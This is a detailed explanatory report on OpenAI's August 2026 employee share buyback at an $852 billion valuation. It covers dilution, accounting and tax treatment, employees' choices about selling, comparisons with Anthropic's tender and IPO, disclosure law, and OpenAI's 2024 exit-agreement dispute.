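The first money arrived on 6 November. Investors had wired about $11 billion and might provide up to $9 billion more over the following weeks, Bloomberg's sources said. That would bring the total to at most $20 billion, a third less than the original target. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026) attributes the cuts to a sharp fall in AI stocks and growing concern about the industry's spending. OpenAI declined to comment.

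It is unclear how much OpenAI has raised since then. On 12 November, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cited a social media post that attributed the $15 billion figure to CNBC. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from 1 December that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion in a first closing and was struggling to find the rest. The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. The lower figure is better supported, since both Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported it.

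The round was still open in early December, and OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. Some investors told the Financial Times that they were frustrated by how little OpenAI disclosed about its finances and worried about how fast it was spending. By then, investors could also buy shares in Anthropic, which had gone public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Investors have paid $11 billion for less than 1 percent of OpenAI, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's difficulty in selling another $9 billion of stock suggests that demand at this price is limited.

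### Whether the buyback confirmed the price

The August buyback is weak support for the March valuation of $852 billion, because OpenAI reused the March price and no outside investor had to decide whether it was still right. SoftBank and the other large investors had agreed on that price by late February, more than five months before news of the buyback came out.

OpenAI also had reasons to pay that price regardless of what the shares were worth. A lower price would have disappointed employees whom competitors were trying to hire and suggested that the March investors had overpaid.

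The employees' decision to sell is some evidence that the price was not far too low. They were free to keep their shares, and many of them knew the business from the inside. If they had generally believed that the shares were worth far more than the offer, OpenAI would have had trouble buying $7 billion of them. Even this evidence is uncertain, because a person who needs money for a house or a tax bill may accept a price they consider too low, especially if they do not know when they can next sell.

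Employees' willingness to sell does not show whether the price favored them or OpenAI. Those who thought the shares were overpriced had the strongest reason to sell.

The $852 billion valuation, which OpenAI reused from March, was probably too low by August. About five weeks after the buyback was first reported, outside investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion, 41 percent higher. Some of the difference may reflect news from those five weeks, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said growth had already sped up after the company launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June.

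## What the buyback cost OpenAI and did for its other shareholders

OpenAI spent about $7 billion in cash to buy back roughly 0.8 percent of its stock, at a valuation of $852 billion. Whether this was good for the remaining shareholders depends mainly on whether that valuation was too high or too low.

### Dilution and its reverse

Dilution is the fall in a shareholder's percentage of a company when the company issues new shares, because the shareholder then has the same number of shares out of a larger total. A buyback has the opposite effect if the company cancels the shares it buys.

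Suppose OpenAI has 852 shares worth $1 billion each. It buys 7 of them, or 0.82 percent, and cancels them, which leaves 845. Someone with 85.2 shares then owns 10.08 percent of the company, up from 10 percent.

The buyback did not make shareholders who kept their shares any richer. Paying out $7 billion reduced OpenAI's value from $852 billion to $845 billion. If the company had 852 shares worth $1 billion each and bought back seven, the remaining 845 would still be worth $1 billion each.

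The result changes if the price was wrong. If OpenAI was worth $1.2 trillion, the figure investors were discussing in September, the 7 shares were worth about $9.9 billion, and the sellers gave up $2.9 billion to the remaining shareholders. The 10 percent holder gained about $290 million. If OpenAI was worth only $600 billion, it paid $7 billion for stock worth $4.9 billion, and the same holder lost about $210 million. Either way, the change is less than half a percent of the holder's stake, because OpenAI bought back so little of its stock.

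Investors in OpenAI's November round paid up to 47 percent more per share than the March price, so their first $11 billion bought roughly as many shares as OpenAI had bought from its staff for $7 billion. Together, the buyback and that $11 billion sale left the other shareholders with about the same percentages of the company and OpenAI with about $4 billion more.

OpenAI may also have kept the repurchased shares to give to staff later. If it hands out all 7, the total returns to 852 and the holder's stake returns to 10 percent. Without the buyback, the same grants would have raised the total to 859 and cut the stake to 9.92 percent. If OpenAI reissues the shares, the buyback prevents dilution rather than reversing it, and the company has in effect turned $7 billion of stock pay into cash pay.

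The company grants enough stock for this to matter. It recorded more than $2.3 billion of stock pay in the first quarter of 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*) and $2.6 billion in the third (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). The second-quarter figure was probably about $2.2 billion, the difference between an operating loss of $12.3 billion with stock pay (CBINEWS, *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧*, 2026) and $10.1 billion without it (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

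The recorded expense for the three quarters totals about $7.1 billion, almost the same as the buyback. But accountants generally value a grant at the share price on the day the company makes it, and OpenAI's share price had risen a lot. Buying back the same number of shares in August would have cost more than the recorded expense, so the buyback probably offset less than nine months of grants.

### Who owns the rest of OpenAI

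The biggest shareholders had the most to gain from a cheap buyback. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it put Microsoft's stake at about 27 percent and the OpenAI Foundation's at about 26 percent. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The new shares in the March round would have cut Microsoft's stake to about 23 percent and the Foundation's to about 22 percent, not counting any stock either bought in the round.

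Cancelling the shares bought in August would have raised Microsoft's and the Foundation's stakes by about 0.2 percentage points each. If OpenAI was really worth $1.2 trillion, each gained around $650 million at the sellers' expense.

Amazon is a newer large shareholder. A Wallstreetcn headline from 1 August, linked from 赵's article, reports that Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment and owned 5 percent of OpenAI. At the March price, $50 billion would buy nearly 6 percent, so the 5 percent figure may be rounded down or based on a larger share count.

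The Foundation controls OpenAI through its right to appoint the directors, which it would keep whether its stake was 22 or 23 percent, so the buyback does not affect who runs the company.

### OpenAI's finances in 2026

OpenAI paid employees $7 billion in the buyback, more than its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. Revenue rose to $10 billion in the third quarter, but the company still had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, including stock pay.

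OpenAI's losses are a poor measure of what it can afford, because they include large items that use no cash. The company lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts reported by Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Its cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeded the money coming in from its business, was only $8 billion that year, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026).

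OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026 and now expects to burn $45 billion over the full year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it had forecast $25 billion. The $7 billion buyback equals about eight weeks of cash burn at the new rate.

Much of the increase may be spending that OpenAI had planned for 2027. 龙 (2026) wrote in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* that OpenAI earlier expected to burn $57 billion that year and now expects to burn $40 billion. The forecast for the two years together has therefore risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion.

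It is also unclear whether the $45 billion includes the buyback. Companies normally classify purchases of their own stock as financing and leave them out of cash burn. If OpenAI did so, the $7 billion is in addition to the $45 billion. Otherwise, the buyback accounts for about a third of the $20 billion increase in the 2026 forecast.

OpenAI had plenty of cash in either case. It held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. At the end of September, after paying employees for their shares, it held more than $100 billion in cash. It had no debt in June, Dina reported in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (2026). It therefore probably had little trouble meeting Delaware's requirement that a company pay for its own shares out of surplus.

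OpenAI's future computing bills are much larger than the buyback. At the end of 2025, it had promised to buy about $665 billion of computing power from cloud companies by 2030, most of it not recorded on its balance sheet. Its forecasts of total spending kept rising during 2026. In February it told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030, while a July presentation gives $856 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The two figures may not cover the same costs.

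The July presentation also forecasts a total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, down from $305 billion in a May version. Spending can rise while the burn falls because partners pay to build much of the infrastructure. OpenAI itself was spending $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment.

| Measure | Amount | Buyback as a share of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | 104% | Dina |
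| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | 70% | Dina |
| Cash burn in 2026, forecast reported in December | $45 billion | 16% | The Information |
| Cash and securities, end of March 2026 | over $73 billion | under 10% | The Next Web |
| Cash, end of September 2026 | over $100 billion | under 7% | 金融界 |
| Cash burn from 2026 to 2030, July forecast | $278 billion | 2.5% | Stan |
| Cloud commitments to 2030, as of end of 2025 | about $665 billion | 1.1% | 龙 |

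OpenAI could afford the buyback, but $7 billion was a significant sum for the company. In early December it was still trying to raise the last $9 billion of its November round. It also has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026).

### Whether the March investors paid the staff

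The buyback came a few months after a huge funding round, and the new investors' money went into the same pool as OpenAI's other cash. That alone doesn't show that they paid for the buyback. OpenAI had $40 billion at the end of December and burned $3.7 billion over the next three months, but had more than $73 billion at the end of March, so about $37 billion of the round must have arrived by then.

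SoftBank's April and July payments added another $20 billion before August, and Amazon had probably also paid the $35 billion that its earlier filings described as conditional. OpenAI's bank balance supports the Wallstreetcn headline on this point. Without Amazon's money, at most about $40 billion of the round could have arrived between April and September. Unless it had also borrowed heavily, OpenAI would then have had to burn less than about $6 billion in those six months to have more than $100 billion left after the buyback. That is hard to believe of a company on course to burn $45 billion in a year.

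No one can trace which dollars went to employees. Without the round, OpenAI could still have paid the $7 billion in August from its existing cash. But the $40 billion it held in December would not have covered this year's expected cash burn, even without a buyback, so it would have had to raise money elsewhere or cut its spending.

OpenAI's customers do not cover its costs, so its remaining cash ultimately comes from investors, and in that sense investors paid the staff. All remaining shareholders shared the cost, because each has a claim on OpenAI's cash in proportion to their stake. The March investors owned about a seventh of the company, so their part of the cost was about $1 billion, and they received a seventh of whatever the remaining shareholders gained together.

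### How a buyback appears in the accounts

A company does not record a profit or loss when it buys its own shares at fair value. Its cash and its equity (the accounting value of what belongs to shareholders) both fall. If the company pays employees more than their shares are worth, US accounting rules generally treat the excess as pay.

Suppose an employee sells the company 100 shares with a fair value of $10 each. If the company pays $10 a share, its equity falls by $1,000 and it records no expense. If it pays $12 a share, $1,000 still comes directly out of equity, but the company records the other $200 as a compensation expense, which adds $200 to its loss for the year.

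OpenAI's employees probably sold common stock at the price investors had paid in March for preferred stock, which has better protection. If OpenAI's accountants valued the common stock at 10 percent less than that price, $700 million of the $7 billion would count as pay. At 30 percent less, it would be $2.1 billion.

OpenAI's results suggest that any such excess was small. Stock pay rose by only about $400 million between the second and third quarters. Even if the buyback caused the whole increase, the excess would be about 6 percent of what OpenAI paid. An excess of $2.1 billion would leave $500 million for all other stock pay in the third quarter, compared with more than $2 billion in each of the previous two quarters. The results are consistent with OpenAI having considered the March price close to fair for common stock, but they are not conclusive, because it could have recorded an excess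 in the second quarter or under cash pay.

### Tax on the company

OpenAI did not owe the 1 percent U.S. tax on the value of shares that companies buy back. The tax took effect in 2023 and applies only to companies whose stock trades on an established securities market, which OpenAI's did not in August 2026.

OpenAI would probably have owed no tax on the buyback even if its shares had been listed all year. The 1% tax on listed companies' buybacks would come to $70 million on $7 billion, but a company can first subtract the value of any stock it issues in the same year, including stock it gives to employees. OpenAI issued far more than $7 billion of stock in the March round alone.

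A company generally can't deduct the cost of buying its own shares from its taxable profit. It can usually deduct any part that counts as pay, but that deduction is of little immediate use to OpenAI because its losses are so large.

### Why OpenAI used its own money

OpenAI has not explained why it left out the investors who had bought employee shares before. Several possible explanations come from commentary or inference, but no report attributes any of them to anyone inside the company.

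金融界's *OpenAI完成70亿美元员工股票回购，8520亿美元估值为IPO铺路* (2026) suggests that the company avoided bringing in new shareholders because it wanted a stable set of them before an IPO. This commentary is not very convincing, because Thrive Capital and SoftBank already owned OpenAI stock and could have bought more without adding any new shareholders. OpenAI had also just let individuals invest more than $3 billion through banks, which doesn't fit well with a wish to limit the number of owners.

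OpenAI had the cash for a buyback, as 赵 noted, and 龙 wrote in June that it had no need to raise more money soon. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI preferred a buyback to outside buyers. It had used outside buyers in October 2025, although it wasn't short of money then either and ended the year with $40 billion.

A better reason to prefer a buyback is that it let OpenAI control the price, although this is only an inference. An outside investor would have wanted to see recent results before agreeing to a valuation of $852 billion, and the second quarter was weak. Revenue grew 18 percent, while the operating loss, including stock pay, grew by about a third. Some shareholders were disappointed, CBINEWS reported on 19 August, citing the Wall Street Journal. A new buyer might have demanded a discount, and a lower price would have embarrassed a company that had filed for an IPO two months earlier.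 By buying the shares itself, OpenAI could reuse the March price without needing an outside investor to accept it.

But outside buyers might have offered more, given the much higher valuation investors were discussing by September. If OpenAI's management already expected a higher valuation, buying at the March price was a bargain for the remaining shareholders. Nothing public shows what management expected when it set the price.

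Weak demand from outside investors is the least likely explanation. OpenAI struggled to raise money in the autumn, but it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion or more, and AI stocks had fallen. It began preparing the buyback around the close of the March round, when demand was strong. Demand could have weakened by the summer, but there are no reports that OpenAI offered the employee shares to investors and failed to sell them.

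OpenAI may also have wanted to limit dilution, which a sale of the employees' shares to SoftBank or Thrive would not have done. Listed technology companies often buy back stock for this reason. This explanation would be stronger if OpenAI had cancelled the shares or set them aside for future grants, but what it did with them is not public.

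## Whether employees gained by selling in August

At the price investors paid in November, the shares that employees sold in August would have been worth roughly $3 billion more. Selling was still a reasonable decision for many of them, because they received a known sum in cash and did not know what the shares would later be worth or when they could next sell.

### Cash now or shares later

An OpenAI employee's salary, unvested stock and savings can all depend on the company, so if it gets into trouble, the employee may lose a job and most of their wealth at once. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of about 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). The largest packages probably pull that average up, but even a much smaller grant can be worth more than everything else a person owns.

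Selling some shares reduces this risk at a fairly low cost. Suppose an employee has $5 million of OpenAI stock and no other savings, and sells $1 million of it. If the price then doubles, the employee has $9 million instead of $10 million, or 10 percent less. If the price halves, the employee has $3 million instead of $2.5 million, or 20 percent more.

Employees who turned down the August offer could hope for another, but OpenAI had not promised one. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, an average of about one every seven or eight months.

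The other way to get cash was to wait for an IPO and then for the end of the lock-up, the period after a listing in which employees and early investors may not sell. Lock-ups commonly last about 180 days. In that case, an employee who kept their shares in August 2026 would have to wait until July 2027 if OpenAI listed in January 2027, and until mid-2028 if it listed at the end of 2027. The share price could fall a long way in that time. It may also fall when the lock-up ends, because many employees can then sell at once.

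Companies can release locked-up shares in stages. Anthropic considered a longer lock-up than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Its final terms, however, let employees, former employees and some others sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading, with a cap of 10 percent of the group's locked-up stock. More shares could become available 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). At the IPO price of $83, the first 316 million shares were worth about $26 billion, nearly four times what OpenAI paid for employees' shares in August. OpenAI has not published any lock-up terms.

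### Tax on the shares and on the sale

Employees can owe income tax on shares they cannot yet sell. At the top rates, federal and California income tax together take about half of the shares' value, so someone who receives $1 million of stock can owe around $500,000. If the price halves before they can sell, the shares will be worth only about as much as the tax bill. The fall in value counts as a capital loss once they sell, but they can deduct it only from capital gains and up to $3,000 a year of other income.

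Many private companies avoid this problem by granting stock units that become shares, and are taxed, only after both a period of service and an event such as an IPO. The number of OpenAI employees who faced a tax bill in August is not public. For those who did, selling shares in the tender offer was a way to pay it.

Employees who sell later are taxed only on the increase in the shares' value since they received them. If they have held the shares for more than a year, the top federal rate on that gain is 23.8 percent, including a tax on investment income, compared with 37 percent for salary. California taxes both at the same rates.

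To stop companies from disguising dividends as buybacks, section 302 of the US tax code treats a buyback payment as a sale only if the holder's stake in the company falls enough. Otherwise, the payment can count as a dividend, and the holder may owe tax on all of it instead of just the gain.

A seller clearly qualifies for sale treatment if their percentage of the company falls by more than a fifth and they hold less than half the votes. Because OpenAI bought back about 0.8 percent of its stock, an employee had to sell about 20.7 percent of their shares to meet that test. Smaller sales can also qualify, since the tax authorities have long accepted modest reductions by people with tiny stakes and no control over the company. Only someone who sold less than about 0.8 percent of their shares would have ended up with a larger percentage of OpenAI than before.

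Even a seller who failed these tests would probably not have received a taxable dividend. A payment is taxed as a dividend only to the extent that the company has profits, as calculated under tax rules, and OpenAI has lost money for years.

The price could matter more, because any amount paid above the value of the common stock would probably count as wages. If an employee sold $1 million of stock at a price 10 percent above its value, about $90,000 would be wages, which would add roughly $14,000 to their federal tax at the top rates.

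### Andrew Ho's case for selling

Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI on 29 July 2026 after eight months. The next day, he advised his former colleagues in a post on X to sell their shares: "I would strongly recommend taking liquidity if you're eligible for tender offers" (Roytburg, *‘I’m just stuck’*, 2026). News of the completed buyback came out 11 days later, so the offer may still have been open when he posted.

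Ho had about $700,000 of OpenAI shares, which he said he could not legally sell until after an IPO and a lock-up. He called them a "huge proportion of my net worth". He had worked at OpenAI for much less than the two years required for its 2025 employee share sale.

Ho thought it somewhat implausible that OpenAI's valuation would double after an IPO, but plausible that it would fall by half. If those were the only two outcomes and were equally likely, $100 of stock would be worth $125 on average. Selling would give the better average result only if the chance of doubling were below one in three.

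But an average is a poor guide for someone with most of their wealth in one stock. Losing half their wealth would usually hurt more than gaining the same number of dollars would help. Economists often model this by treating a halving of wealth as being as bad as a doubling is good. On that assumption, a person whose whole wealth is in OpenAI stock should sell if the stock is less likely to double than to halve. Ho's advice therefore made most sense for employees like him, and less for someone who already had millions in other investments.

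Ho also estimated that an AI company would need about $100 billion to $200 billion of revenue a year to support a $1 trillion valuation. According to QbitAI's *OpenAI前员工刚跑路就喊话* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina that links to his posts, he assumed a share price of 20 times earnings and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service) of 80 percent.

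The arithmetic works if the company also has large costs beyond running its models:

- A $1 trillion company valued at 20 times earnings must earn $50 billion a year.
- With an 80 percent gross margin and no other costs, it could earn that on revenue of $62.5 billion.
- On revenue of $100 billion, it must keep half as profit, which leaves 30 percent for research, other costs and tax.
- On revenue of $200 billion, it must keep a quarter, which leaves 55 percent for them.

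The 80 percent margin was generous to OpenAI. PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private markets, put OpenAI's gross margin at 33 percent. At that margin, OpenAI would need about $150 billion of revenue to earn $50 billion, even if it spent nothing on research. But Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gross profit from GPT-5 during its four months as OpenAI's main model was less than the company's research spending in the four months before the model's launch.

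Ho's revenue target looks closer than his profit target. Deutscher reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, up 77 percent in a year. At that rate, it would pass $100 billion around the end of 2027 and $200 billion in early 2029. But Ho's main worry was that competition from cheap models would force the leading companies to spend more and more on training, which could happen even if revenue keeps growing.

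Valuing OpenAI by its sales gives a much lower target. PitchBook's *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion*, written in the third quarter, calculated that OpenAI needed $29 billion of annualized revenue to be worth $1 trillion at its own valuation multiple of 34.1 times sales, or $49 billion at Anthropic's multiple of 20.5. OpenAI had passed both figures by the end of September. But this method starts from the prices investors already pay, so it cannot show that Ho was wrong to call those prices too high.

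A share price of 20 times earnings is also low for a company growing this fast. Investors might pay more, mainly if they expected rapid growth to continue. Ho told Roytburg that many of his colleagues did expect this, because they thought AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves. Ho disagreed, arguing that models were poor at choosing experiments and recognising important results.

Ho's pessimism about the company is more credible because he owned its stock and could not sell it. But his argument that progress would depend on new data for hard-to-check tasks also helps promote the business he had just started, which sells training data to AI companies.

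### Anthropic's employee sale and the case for holding

OpenAI staff had a recent example, at Anthropic, of what keeping their shares could bring. In early February 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* described a plan to let Anthropic employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, excluding new investment. *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched the sale later that month, after closing a funding round at a valuation of $380 billion, including new investment. The two valuations probably imply the same price per share.

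Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of Anthropic stock, but employees sold less. The final amount is not public, though it was probably less than $5 billion. The Information estimated in June that employee share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic had totaled $14 billion over five years, and that OpenAI's staff received more than $9 billion of that. The rest covers all of Anthropic's sales, including an earlier one in 2025.

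金融界, citing The Information, suggests that some Anthropic employees expected a better price after an IPO. They had more reason to expect one within days of the sale closing, when Anthropic disclosed that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T* (Smalera, 2026). About a week later, Bloomberg reported that investors were offering to invest at a valuation of $800 billion. Smalera writes for Augment, which trades private shares and so benefits from interest in them, but the later prices support the account.

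By May, Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, including $65 billion of new investment. OpenAI employees deciding that summer whether to sell could see that Anthropic's share price had more than doubled within a few months of its employee share sale.

Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion counting all shares and stock awards (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The IPO raised $81.3 billion, a record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

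Anthropic's share price rose roughly fourfold between its staff sale in early 2026 and the end of its first trading day in November. This estimate subtracts the new money raised at each step from the company's valuation, but it ignores stock issued to employees in the meantime, which would lower it somewhat. Someone who sold $1 million of stock in the staff sale gave up shares worth about $4 million in November.

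Much of that gain was still unrealized in early December. Staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026), but the next release was not due until mid-December.

Anthropic's experience is a weak guide to what OpenAI's employees should have expected, because few companies of its size have ever more than tripled their annualized revenue in a few months, as Anthropic did. SpaceX is a less encouraging example. It listed in June, and 金融界 reported in August that its share price had fallen sharply after the IPO and that OpenAI's advisers worried about the effect on demand for OpenAI's own shares.

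### What the August shares were worth in November

OpenAI paid about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Investors in the November 2026 round accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the simplest estimate of what the August shares were worth by then is:

**$7 billion × 1,250 ÷ 852 = about $10.3 billion**

This is $3.3 billion, or 47 percent, more than the sellers received. The calculation assumes that OpenAI had the same number of shares in both deals and that the $1.25 trillion excludes the money raised in November. Dina reported that it does, but Deutscher did not specify. Issuing new shares between the two deals would reduce the estimate, and cancelling the shares bought in August would raise it slightly.

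| What $1.25 trillion includes | Change in number of shares | Value of the August shares | Gain forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new money | None | $10.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| No new money | 3% more | $10.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $20 billion of new money | None | $10.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| $20 billion of new money | 5% more | $9.6 billion | $2.6 billion |

The 5 percent increase is probably too high, because the $7.1 billion of stock pay that OpenAI recorded in the first nine months of 2026 equals only about 0.8 percent of the company at the March price. A figure of about $10 billion is therefore reasonable.

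Ho gained on paper because he couldn't follow his own advice to sell. If his $700,000 valuation of his shares was based on the March price, they were worth about $1 million at the November price, though he still couldn't sell them.

The sellers could not have received $10 billion in November. OpenAI was selling new shares in that round, and there are no reports that it let employees sell theirs too. It also had trouble finding buyers for the last $9 billion of its own stock, so another $10 billion from employees would probably have forced the price down. The November price may also have been for preferred shares, not common stock.

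Most sellers probably kept some stock, so they also gained from the rise. The employee who had $5 million of shares and sold $1 million would have about $6.9 million in cash and stock at the November price, compared with $7.3 million if they had sold nothing. Selling left them with 6 percent less on paper, but they had $1 million before tax that no longer depended on OpenAI.

Whether sellers gained also depends on what they did with the money. Stan reported that US stock indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic listed on 19 November, so sellers who had moved their August proceeds into a broad index fund had probably lost money by then, unlike those who had paid off a mortgage or a tax bill.

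The rise in price is also weak evidence about whether selling in August was sensible. The day before Ho gave his advice, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, had fallen to at least 10 percent below its recent high. OpenAI had also just had a weak first half of the year. A fall in its valuation was a serious possibility, and employees who sold to protect themselves against one made a sound decision, even though it did not happen. Anthropic's example and OpenAI's summer growth suggested that holding was the better choice for employees with plenty of other savings and no need for cash, though it was still risky.

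### Whether the price was fair

Sellers have more reason to complain if OpenAI knew in August that its shares were worth more than it was paying. The company had chosen the price by mid-June, when The Information reported that it was planning an offer at the March price. According to Wilson's account of that report, planning began the week OpenAI filed its draft IPO documents. CNBC's source said it began around March, so the company may have settled the details in June.

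OpenAI's business then improved. Its president, Greg Brockman, credited the June launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, coding tools and a workplace product called ChatGPT Work. Managers who followed daily sales could have seen the improvement in July, before or while employees were deciding whether to sell.

An 11 August article on 金融界 offers some support for this but is hard to interpret. It says, without naming a source, that OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue in July exceeded the total for the whole second quarter. Taken literally, this means very little, because it compares a twelve-month figure with a three-month one. The original claim may have been that OpenAI added more recurring revenue in July than in the previous three months, which would be a striking acceleration.

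The same article reports that Sam Altman had rejected any plan to list at a valuation below $1 trillion, which is at least 17 percent above the price OpenAI was paying its staff. Altman was therefore holding out for a higher price to sell shares than his company was paying to buy them. His refusal is not good evidence that the shares were worth that much, since advisers had told him that an IPO in 2026 would probably require a lower valuation.

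Talks with investors about a $1.2 trillion valuation became public in mid-September, but their start date is not public. If investors had approached OpenAI with such figures before employees committed to sell, the company had information that would have changed many employees' decisions. If the talks began in September, it had no such offers to disclose.

US law is stricter with a company that buys its own stock than with other buyers, who do not always have to share what they know. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers both private and listed companies, courts generally expect the company either to disclose material non-public facts or not to buy. A fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to sell. For something that may not happen, such as a funding round under discussion, courts consider both how likely it is and how much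 it would matter. A serious offer at $1.2 trillion would almost certainly be material, though a casual remark from one investor probably would not.

In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled maker of skin treatments, for buying back employees' shares at low prices without telling them that private equity firms had proposed much higher valuations. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline had agreed in 2009 to buy Stiefel at a share price several times what those employees received. Nobody has publicly accused OpenAI of anything similar.

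Many current employees could see how quickly customers were adopting the new products, and some worked on those products. Former employees could not see this and relied much more on what OpenAI told them. The documents OpenAI gave sellers have not been made public, so it is unknown whether they included July's revenue or mentioned any investor interest at a higher price.

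## Who may sell, and how that affects staff

OpenAI decided who could accept the August offer and how much each person could sell. Most private companies have this power over their staff's shares. For someone whose wealth is mostly company stock, these limits can matter as much as the price.

An employee can own vested shares and be sure of keeping them, but have no chance to sell them. Andrew Ho was in this position when he left OpenAI in July 2026.

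OpenAI now lets new staff earn shares sooner. They once had to work there for 12 months before any of their stock vested. The company cut this wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the wait entirely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Under the 12-month rule, Ho would have left after eight months with no vested stock.

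OpenAI still controls sales of its shares. In a July notice, OpenAI (2025) warned that nobody may transfer its equity without its written consent, and that any transfer without it is void. The restriction includes indirect methods such as digital tokens backed by shares and "forward" contracts, in which a holder typically takes money now and promises to deliver shares later. It also covers pledges, so employees need consent even to use their shares as security for a loan.

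Companies have ordinary reasons for such rules. A US company with too many outside shareholders must start filing public reports, even if it never lists on an exchange. Unauthorised deals can also leave buyers with nothing.

### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on the safety of future AI systems, resigned. Former employees said very little about why people were leaving. A few days later, the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) offered an explanation for their silence. It described an exit agreement that barred people from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

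Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but companies rarely threaten to take back stock that people have already earned. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual".

One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left without signing. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than people. He said that by refusing to sign, he had given up what would probably have become a huge sum.

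OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a policy change. When she asked OpenAI whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson answered only that the statement "reflects reality".

Altman responded on X the day after the article appeared. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman acknowledged the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it. Altman also said the company was already changing the documents.

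The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked company documents that cast doubt on Altman's account, including incorporation documents from April 2023 that he had signed. His signature does not prove that he had noticed the provision, but it makes his statement harder to accept without further explanation.

OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled any equity could be true even if the agreement kept people quiet. The company would have no reason to cancel the shares of someone who signed for fear of losing them and then said nothing.

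Later that month, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity under any circumstances. It also said it would release former employees from non-disparagement terms that bound only the employee. It is unclear whether everyone affected received a release.

Even with a promise that OpenAI would not cancel their shares, former employees could still fear that the company would shut them out of the next sale. Goldman reported that OpenAI's earlier tender offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalized those who joined competitors. In June 2024, OpenAI told staff that it had changed this policy too, and that current and former employees could now "participate equally" in its annual tender offers.

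### What former employees could sell afterwards

Former employees fared better than before in SoftBank's offer six months later, but current staff had priority if holders offered to sell more stock than SoftBank would buy.

This priority probably made no difference, but it could have made a large one. Suppose former employees held $800 million of the $2 billion of qualifying stock and everyone had tried to sell all their shares. Current staff would have sold everything, while the $400 million shortfall would have limited former employees to selling half of their stock.

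OpenAI seems to have dropped the penalty for joining a competitor. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 and co-founded Anthropic, appeared to qualify for the SoftBank sale. Anthropic would not say whether any of its employees were taking part.

In October 2025, former employees had the same $30 million limit as current staff, according to Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day*. If current staff had priority again, that probably made no difference, because the sale fell well short of its maximum.

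| Sale | Current employees | Former employees |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | Could take part | Found it harder to take part, with penalties for joining competitors |
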